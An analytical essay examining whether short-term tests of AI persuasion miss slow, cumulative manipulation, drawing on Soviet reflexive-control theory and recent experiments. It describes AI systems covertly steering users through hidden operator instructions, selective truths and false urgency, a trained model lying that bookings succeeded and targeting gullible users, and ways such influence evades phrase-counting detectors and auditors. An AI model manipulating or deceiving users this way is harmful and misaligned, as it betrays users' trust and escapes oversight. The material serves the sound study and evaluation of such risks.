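
Writers on reflexive control have long accepted that it can use true information. Clifford Reid, an American who drew ten mechanisms of reflexive control from Soviet sources, included giving an opponent "portions of the truth". A Russian military article from 2006, which Thomas (2019) quotes in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, recommends false information but accepts partly true information under certain conditions. Chotikul explains that some truth is needed because material with no basis in reality will put the target on his guard. She also treats selecting messages as a way to exercise control, separate from interfering with how the target processes them.

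Russia may have used reflexive control before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when it sent loaded amphibious warships from the Baltic to the Black Sea in plain sight of NATO countries. Some experts thought it would have made more military sense to move the troops overland and embark them in Crimea. De Kievit, a Dutch marine officer writing in the *Militaire Spectator*, believes Moscow expected NATO to tell Kyiv about the ships and wanted the news to reinforce Ukrainian fears of an attack in the south-east. This motive is an inference, but anyone who reported the ships was reporting accurately.

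Selecting which evidence to pass on can greatly change what even a careful reader believes. Suppose ten sound studies bear on whether a policy works, five in favour and five against. A reader starts at even odds, doubles the odds that the policy works for each favourable study, and halves them for each unfavourable one. All ten studies would leave the odds at one to one. If an adviser passes on only four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, the odds become 2⁴ × ½, or eight to one, a probability of about 89 per cent. The reader has weighed each study correctly and is wrong only in treating the five as a fair sample.

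A fact-checker would pass all five studies, because the bias lies in which studies reached the reader. Fact-checking can still expose an operation that depends on a falsehood. In March 2022, hackers put out a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering, and Zelensky rebutted it almost immediately. But when every premise is true, detecting the bias requires knowing about the five missing studies or collecting enough of the adviser's answers to see a pattern in what they leave out. Audits for selective emphasis are meant to find such patterns.

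### A conversational AI as the controller

An AI assistant can have most of what the method requires. Take the man who asked his assistant for help with overspending, and suppose a bank has secretly paid the operator to steer him towards its savings account. The assistant's stored profile serves as the model of the target, recording that he missed two payments in the spring and dislikes having his money locked away. His filter includes a habit of checking interest rates, but he never asks which accounts the assistant has left out.

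The assistant truthfully tells him that the bank's account allows withdrawals at any time, but does not mention that the rate drops after six months. It also ranks the options by ease of access instead of by the interest they would earn over five years. This changes the rule he uses to compare them, much as Ionov advised commanders to change how an enemy makes decisions. If the assistant adds that the offer closes on Friday, he has less time to think. He then chooses the account himself and can give sensible reasons for it.

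*Reflexive Games in Management* (Schumann, 2018) describes the task in a reflexive game as making the opponent's actions transparent while keeping one's own obscure. An operator who can read the conversations has this advantage from the start, because the user cannot see the hidden instructions. Most users probably do not think the assistant has an interest in what they decide, which puts them at degree 0 in Leonenko's ranking.

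Feedback gives the assistant a further advantage over a general. A user often replies within seconds, and the assistant can try a different framing if the first one fails. An enemy seldom reveals what he made of a planted document, although Chotikul reports that in Soviet experiments, reflexive control could work without feedback.

Leonenko did consider computers, but as aids to the target or as targets themselves. He thought they could help a target see through a deception by calculating the options quickly, but might also be easier to fool because they lack human intuition. A computer can still help the target in practice. The man with the savings account could ask an assistant from another provider the same question, and it may mention the falling rate.

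Reflexive control assumes an adversary who first picks the decision they want the target to make, then chooses premises that will lead to it. A hidden instruction fits that description because whoever wrote it had such a plan. The comparison fails for sycophancy and drift, where no one planned the outcome, even if the user's beliefs have moved a long way.

The timescale also differs, because most of the theory's examples concern a single military or political decision, such as where to station troops, rather than years of influence on someone's opinions. Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018), in a passage from *Russian reflexive control* quoted in Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control* (2024), compare the controller to a barrister cross-examining a witness. The target makes a series of decisions, each discarding a good option, until he has only bad ones left. They call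 this a "persistent campaign", and it is closer to slow manipulation than the fake missiles are. But the barrister knows which answer he is working towards and when he has got it, whereas an opinion about basic income can keep shifting indefinitely. The comparison also doesn't show whether small changes of mind last.

One piece of Soviet advice does apply here. Chotikul says a controller should avoid repeating techniques so that the opponent cannot work out what is happening. Slow manipulation has to keep pushing in the same direction, but it can vary its methods. An assistant might cite a study one week, tell an anecdote the next and then leave something out, so a detector that searched for a recurring phrase would miss the manipulation.

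### Doubts about the theory

Critics call reflexive control vague, and its supporters do apply the term broadly. Lefebvre counted "deceit in general" as an achievement of reflexive control. Thomas's 2019 report lists about twenty uses, including arms negotiations, inspection satellites, the publication of military doctrine and a phishing email from 2012. Supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny opened what looked like instructions for a rally and downloaded software that crashed their computers. Thomas counts this because they took the harmful step themselves, but by that standard almost every confidence trick would qualify. De Kievit widens the theory further by adding a mechanism called disruption, which covers attacks on satellite links and the jamming of air defences. Jamming mostly deprives an enemy of information, so it fits poorly in a theory about supplying it.

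The success stories have a different weakness, because people usually tell them after the event. In October 1993 opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. Thomas heard from an interior ministry lieutenant that the security services let a crowd overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation in which two officers discussed storming the building and killing the speaker of parliament. In his account, the speaker and his chief ally came out within minutes and urged the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. The story may be true, but leaders of an uprising have other reasons to want a television station, and nobody had recorded in advance what the broadcast was supposed to make them do.

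Larger claims are even harder to check. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* credits reflexive control with keeping the United States and its European allies largely passive after 2014, though those governments had other reasons to avoid a conflict with a nuclear power. Some Russians believe that Washington drew the Soviet Union into ruinous spending with the same technique, by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* describes many claims about the effects of Russian interference as "informed speculation" because they lack a credible framework. It proposes reflexive control as that framework, but reflexive control can explain any outcome after the fact, so it is little help in checking those claims.

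Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia's aims were fairly clear and the results were public. De Kievit identifies nine mechanisms of reflexive control in the campaign and finds that most of the effort failed. Russian media portrayed Zelensky as a Nazi and a drug addict, and Putin appealed to Ukrainian officers to turn on their government. The army did not rebel, and it had to turn volunteers away for lack of weapons. The likeliest success was that Ukraine had stationed its strongest units near the Donbas in the east, which left the defenders around Kyiv outnumbered twelve to one. But Russia had been backing a war in the Donbas for eight years, so Ukraine had good reason to keep its best troops there anyway. Even in this campaign, some of the mechanisms look as if they were fitted to events afterwards. De Kievit suggests that the destruction of Mariupol may have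 influenced Ukraine's later withdrawal from Sievierodonetsk, but the troops there were almost surrounded, which was reason enough to retreat.

Klarić and Mandić, who study Russian influence in Serbia, acknowledge that many experts find the concept of reflexive control too vague, but reply that its impact is "very tangible, significant, and long-lasting". They also compare it to the Yeti, often discussed and hard to observe in action, and say that it leaves no clear evidence. These claims conflict, because an effect that leaves no evidence cannot also be tangible. Their Serbian material includes a poll in which 69 per cent agreed that the West was working to destroy their national identity. The poll shows what people thought, but resentment over Kosovo could have produced the same answer without any Russian influence.

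De Kievit argues more convincingly that one failed campaign does not refute the theory, since Russian planners may have misjudged the Ukrainians and could learn from the mistake. This is reasonable if reflexive control is a method of planning. A method can be worth knowing about even when people apply it badly, and the advice to study someone's filter before choosing what to tell them is sound enough. But the theory's claim about how well such influence works remains largely untested. A proper test would record the intended decision beforehand and include a control group. Researchers can run that experiment on the users of an AI assistant, although no army could run it on enemy generals.

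## What current tests of AI persuasion measure

Tens of thousands of people have taken part in randomised experiments on persuasion by AI. In the standard design, participants rate a belief just before and just after a single conversation. Google now uses such experiments to help decide whether a new model is safe to release.

### Skilled humans as the yardstick

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the standard design to compare leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, using three questions scored from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive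 conversations had a median length of 14 minutes and six messages from each side. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders had an incentive to do well, since the best in each skilled group won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. In the table, the humans' effect is the number of points they moved people, relative to the control group.

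| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance.

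The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

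This is good evidence, but the researchers changed length and speed together and never varied the number of claims on its own, so they cannot be certain which of these factors matters. If the amount of information is the main cause of AI's advantage in this test, an assistant that slips one favourable remark into a reply about a mortgage loses most of that advantage.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, and the AI by about 21p.

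These figures apply to people who volunteered for a paid study and stayed for a whole conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study.

### False claims and selective truths

If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a model should be able to persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, and randomly assigned each to a model that argued for or against the theory. They did not include a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted about an unrelated subject.

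The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against the theory. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar changes, so its safeguards made little difference. Newer models varied more. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro increased belief by between 16 and 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points.

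Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting conspiracies to 4.6 points, but its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11 points. The model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote once it began listing facts. Even when it followed instructions, it persuaded people less than it did without the accuracy requirement.

The models could mislead people even with accurate claims. Costello and colleagues scored the models' claims with an automated fact-checker and looked at the quarter of conversations that were most accurate. In the first two experiments, the promoting model still raised belief by about 11 points in these conversations. It did this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, like the adviser who passes on four favourable studies and only one unfavourable one.

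The choice of measure also affects the result. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Promoting it increased that share by at most nine points, which could be chance, even with models that had clearly raised private belief. Researchers who looked only at public posts could easily have missed that rise in belief.

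In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading one. The researchers then told participants who had the misleading conversation that the AI had probably misled them, and a second model corrected its false claims. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and addressed each false claim individually, and a person who never learns of the influence would not get such a correction.

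### Advice with a hidden goal

When an AI discusses a conspiracy theory or a policy, participants can soon tell which side it is on. Its aim can be much harder to detect when it gives advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants an imaginary person's situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Participants rated four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best, then talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

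One version of the AI was meant to be helpful. Another had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of established manipulation techniques. In the financial scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative version. The paper gives the rate for the helpful version as 28 per cent in its results section but 36 per cent in its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42 per cent for the manipulative versions and 13 per cent for the helpful one.

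Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. The researchers did not ask whether the assistant had a hidden motive, but in the financial group 13 per cent of those who used the second version and 29 per cent of those who used the third mentioned signs of one. The list of techniques may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. The products were fictional and unbranded, so participants had little besides the assistant's advice to judge them by. They also risked no money, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to how people choose real products.

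Akbulut and colleagues tested covert goals on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, investment and health supplements. One version received a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Another received the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. After the conversation, participants made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

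An automated judge checked the policy conversations and found manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies from the first version and 8.8 per cent from the second. Yet the two versions usually did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs or behaviour, but this was a correlation, and the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Sabour and colleagues had also found that adding techniques to a hidden goal made little difference. Both results suggest that a detector that counts manipulative phrases could give a low score to a conversation that greatly changed someone's beliefs or behaviour.

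The influence was strongest in investment and weakest in health. On health supplements, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the information cards that the control group read. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore cannot test a model on one subject in one country and assume the result holds for other subjects or countries.

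The scoring makes these results hard to compare with those of Hackenburg and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues counted people who initially disagreed with the model's goal as having changed position only if they crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 10 to 45 did not.

### How long one conversation's effect lasts

Costello et al., Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. all took their final measurements in the same session as the conversation. They also told participants afterwards what had really happened. Researchers are ethically required to do this when an experiment has misled people, but it means they can't find out how long the influence would have lasted without the explanation.

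Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed up on the effects of covert influence by a chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the acts, participants then talked with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and for another four, they talked with one that kept to other subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for a stricter view if it was below.

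Forty-seven people returned after 14 to 16 days. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 immediately afterwards and 6.8 two weeks later. Where it had argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the control cases hardly changed. The later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones, so the data support the conclusion that the effect lasted, but not the abstract's description of it as growing over the two weeks.

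Regression to the mean could also look like persuasion in this design. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control cases mixed high and low first ratings, so their average would not reveal this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction in which the chatbot pushed would test this better.

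Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer. In September 2026 they invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments, about two-thirds of the original group, rated the same issues again. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations, with a median of ten. This is the longest follow-up of persuasion by conversational AI so far, as earlier ones had stopped at one or two months.

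In the conversations with follow-up data, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining effect, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

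About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes therefore remained. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, though they used the same statistical models. A two-point shift matters little to one person, but it is surprising that this much remained ten months after a 14-minute conversation.

The follow-up does not show when the rest of the effect disappeared. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, it would have taken three to four months to halve. It could equally have dropped to about two points within a week and stayed there. This matters for slow manipulation, where each small effect has to last until the next remark. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and researchers have begun to test this in experiments lasting several weeks.

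### Where the tests enter safety decisions

Google has built manipulation tests into its release process. It added manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in September 2025, and a company representative told Axios that its new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

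Google assesses a new frontier model against this threshold before the model's first external release, and reassesses later versions if their abilities have grown meaningfully. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google must put safeguards in place and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the threshold as a companion to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Their method also produced the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which is the public document describing the model.

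The threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could mean ten minutes or ten months, and sets no time period for evaluation. The published experiments used a single sitting. A model that substantially shifted beliefs over a year would meet the definition, but these experiments would not measure the shift.

Google recommends a moderate level of security against theft of a model capable of harmful manipulation, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is reasonable for a campaign that people notice, but weaker for slow manipulation, because extra time helps only if someone discovers it.

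The framework also has a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for the risk of models escaping human control, but not for manipulation.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk and graded it from low to critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI explained that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a category for research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now handle persuasion as a wider question for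 society and regulators, or under its existing policies.

A ban on political manipulation applies to customers who set out to campaign, but it does not measure how persuasive a model is. The 2025 framework does not track persuasion, so it sets no time horizon for evaluating it. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit European and Californian law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

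Akbulut and colleagues describe both the EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques, for instance, only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Because harm can appear years after the first conversation, this kind of definition does not limit evaluation to one sitting. But it leaves open when developers should measure the harm. Experimenters may not cause volunteers significant harm to see how long it takes, so Akbulut and colleagues used small, harmless choices as a substitute.

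Other developers have started to mention manipulation or related risks in their public documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples, but say that standards for evaluating manipulation are still at an early stage.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run some of the largest studies of AI persuasion. It reports three experiments in which more than 76,000 people discussed over 700 political issues with 19 models. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) says the institute had studied nearly 100,000 participants in all by December 2025. Gausen, who works there, divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, and reports that leading models shifted people's views by 12 to 16 percentage points.

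UK AISI does not use a single time frame for its evaluations. It supported the work of Hackenburg and colleagues, which included follow-up at up to ten months, and has also run longitudinal studies of AI companionship. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. The test does not measure anyone's beliefs, so a model could pass it and still carry out a hidden instruction to promote a basic income.

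## The argument that short tests miss slow manipulation

The worry that current tests would miss slow manipulation rests on five premises:

1. Something pushes the user in the same direction, session after session.
2. Each step is too small or too ordinary for anyone to flag.
3. The steps add up.
4. The user neither notices the change nor corrects it.
5. Tests stop before the effect is large enough to measure.

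If all five hold, an assistant could pass every test and still greatly change what its users believe. A more modest conclusion is that today's tests could not detect slow manipulation if it were happening. This is easier to defend because it requires only that the steps are small and the tests are short, but it leaves open whether slow manipulation is happening. The full argument depends most on the claim that the steps accumulate, which also has the least evidence.

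### Premise 1: something pushes in the same direction

A push can come from an instruction, from the way a developer trained the model, or from a goal of the model's own.

An instruction is the simplest source. A developer can put one in the system prompt, the text a model receives before every conversation, and so can an operator, a company that builds its product on someone else's model. Velez and colleagues created their basic-income assistant with only one undisclosed change to the prompt. If an operator later switches to a newer model, the same instruction can keep pushing users the same way.

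Training can unintentionally reward a model for manipulating people. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score depends on how pleased people are, the model can raise it by giving better answers or by making people easier to please.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when this second route pays. Most training methods treat what a person wants as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the person's state of mind, θ, change over time, partly because of what the system does. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which is a rule for scoring the system's actions. A system that tries to please people at every moment maximises

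R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where aₜ is the system's action at step t and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step.

The main example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score the conspiracy material at −100 the first time he saw it, but it would change him, and he would score each later showing at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Before the change, Bob would have wanted the system never to show him such material, even if he would later come to like it. The numbers are invented. The result doesn't require the system to have any ill will towards Bob.

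Scoring every action by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this example but can fail in others. If he already believed in conspiracies, this rule would reward the system for keeping him that way. A therapy chatbot using the same rule could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that a patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system often had to do nothing.

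Carroll and colleagues also studied the optimisation horizon, which is how many steps ahead training counts rewards. When the horizon is shorter than N steps, a system in training cannot carry out influence that takes N steps. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase the reward. They proved a version of this for simple cases in which a person's state of mind can change only once. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, causing the change is the best policy when the horizon is long enough.

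Shortening a system's horizon can remove some incentives to manipulate but leave others in place, because some influence is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but reduces readers' trust in the site. A system that optimizes only one step ahead takes the click into account but not the later loss of trust.

### What training on approval has produced

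Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

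In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error they could not see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Such questions are harder to catch than a lie because a friend might ask them too.

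In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of these users gullible enough to reward the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

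This experiment showed that training on approval can produce manipulation, including manipulation aimed at particular people. It did not produce slow manipulation, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The experiment involved no real users, though the researchers argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of people responded as the gullible users did.

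In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues more generally that when raters favour affirmation, a model learns to confuse supporting someone with endorsing their beliefs.

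The GPT-4o episode confirms that training on user approval can distort a deployed product, but sycophancy does not push all users toward the same belief. Training on approval could do that if a particular belief makes almost any user more satisfied or loyal, such as the belief that the assistant understands them better than their friends do. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a deployed assistant.

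Some developers train for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, the team compared each new version with the current one for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions tested this way increased engagement, and the largest rise in how much active users engaged was 19.4 per cent.

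Training rewarded only one reply at a time. The main reward came from a model that predicted which of two replies trained annotators would find more engaging. The team also built predictors of users' behaviour, such as whether someone would write back within ten minutes, but used two of these only to select training examples. The seven-day comparisons extended the time horizon slightly, because they influenced which training methods Meta kept. Neither the training nor the comparisons would have rewarded influence that took a month to increase engagement.

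This counts against the idea that current training teaches models to plan a campaign lasting years. But slow manipulation does not require such a plan, because a habit that is rewarded in a single reply will recur in every session, and its effects could build up. Nie and colleagues measured engagement, not whether their characters changed anyone's beliefs.

### Would the push stay constant?

The remaining possible source, a goal of the model's own, is the most speculative. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey from a team based largely at Peking University, traces deceptive tendencies to three features of training. A model may imitate deception in its training data, its reward may measure the wrong thing, or the model may learn a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere (goal misgeneralisation). The survey defines "sustained deception" as a series of signals that gradually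 shape someone's beliefs, keep those beliefs away from the truth and benefit the system as a result. The definition does not require intent. It fits a model that slowly convinces users it is more reliable than it is, but it fits the basic-income assistant poorly, because an opinion about policy may be neither true nor false.

A model would also have to keep the same goal for a long time, and current models do not hold their views very firmly. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted a great deal after debate and persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' stated beliefs and their behavior could change separately. A model whose views shift during a conversation may push one user in several directions or follow the user's lead.

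Developers also keep changing their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each could have removed an accidental tendency. Such updates are a serious obstacle to a lasting push from a goal that one model happened to acquire. They matter less if the push comes from a reward, because the developer may train the next version on the same reward. They hardly affect a hidden instruction, so an instruction is the most credible source of a push lasting two years.

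### Premise 2: each step looks ordinary

Studies of writing assistants provide some of the best evidence that small, ordinary-looking steps can influence people. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a model set up to argue for one side. The model affected both what these participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

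*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone feeling pushed. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A participant who reviewed each accepted suggestion would find nothing to object to, like the reader who weighs five sound studies without knowing that five others are missing. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is not strictly causal.

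Automated reviewers have a similar difficulty. Williams and colleagues asked language models to judge whether conversations were harmful. The judges did well when the model under review openly encouraged drug use or extreme politics, but could miss subtler manipulation, such as discouraging a user from making a booking or leaving out the risks of a harmful choice.

However, testers can also compare many replies instead of inspecting each one alone. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can repeatedly send it the same questions and look for a change. A hundred remarks in favour of basic income may each look harmless but form an obvious pattern side by side. This method works best when the persuasion reaches every user. An auditor posing as a typical user would have learned little about Williams and colleagues' model, which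 behaved badly with only one user in fifty.

Small steps also limit the manipulator's effect. To have more effect, an assistant must raise its subject more often or argue for it harder, and Velez and colleagues expect either change to make the manipulation easier to detect. Steps too small to notice can matter only if they accumulate.

### Premise 3: the steps add up

A simple model shows what accumulation depends on. Let sₜ be how far a user's belief has shifted after t weeks, in standard deviations. Each week the user forgets or discounts a fraction d of the existing shift, and the assistant adds a push g:

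sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)sₜ + g

If d is zero, the shift after t weeks is g × t, and it grows for as long as the push continues. If d is greater than zero, the weekly loss grows with the shift until it equals the weekly push, and the shift levels off at g/d.

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that g is 0.005 SD a week, roughly the effect of one slightly persuasive remark. The table gives the resulting shift in SD at three rates of decay.

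| Weekly decay | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 26 | Week 52 | Week 104 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.130 | 0.260 | 0.520 | None |
| 2% | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.102 | 0.163 | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

If the effect doesn't decay, the user moves by 0.52 SD over two years, more than people typically move in a single openly persuasive conversation. If it decays by 10 per cent a week, the shift never passes 0.05 SD, however long the assistant continues. Yet at week 8 the two cases differ by only about 0.012 SD, or 0.3 of a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

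An eight-week experiment can therefore barely distinguish a harmless influence from a large one. Velez and colleagues measured a shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. All three week-8 figures in the table fall inside that interval. Their weekly surveys showed no clear rise, but the margins of error were easily wide enough to hide a rise of 0.005 SD a week.

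The rate of decay therefore matters most. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD over three weeks. If it shrank by the same proportion each week, the loss was about 16 per cent a week, and the total effect of a weekly push of 0.005 SD would level off near 0.03 SD. The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues implies a slower loss of about 4 per cent a week and a ceiling near 0.12 SD. Both estimates are rough, and both describe what happens after a single conversation. Beliefs absorbed over many months might fade more slowly.

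Decay may also be uneven. Suppose that a seventh of each week's push never fades and the rest decays at 10 per cent a week. A seventh is about the share of the original effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after ten months. The shift at week 8 would be 0.030 SD, almost the same as with ordinary 10 per cent decay. After two years it would be 0.117 SD, more than twice the shift under ordinary decay, and still rising. Most of it would come from the seventh that never fades.

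In the model, every week's push is equally strong. But users may tire of the subject, or the people who were easiest to persuade may have little further to move. Either would slow growth even without decay. The push could also strengthen as users come to trust the assistant.

Some evidence suggests that repeated exposure to a biased system can change a person's own judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at sets of 12 faces and decided whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased as a result. But these were quick judgements about faces in one experiment, and political opinions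 may change differently over two years.

### Competing information and scarce openings

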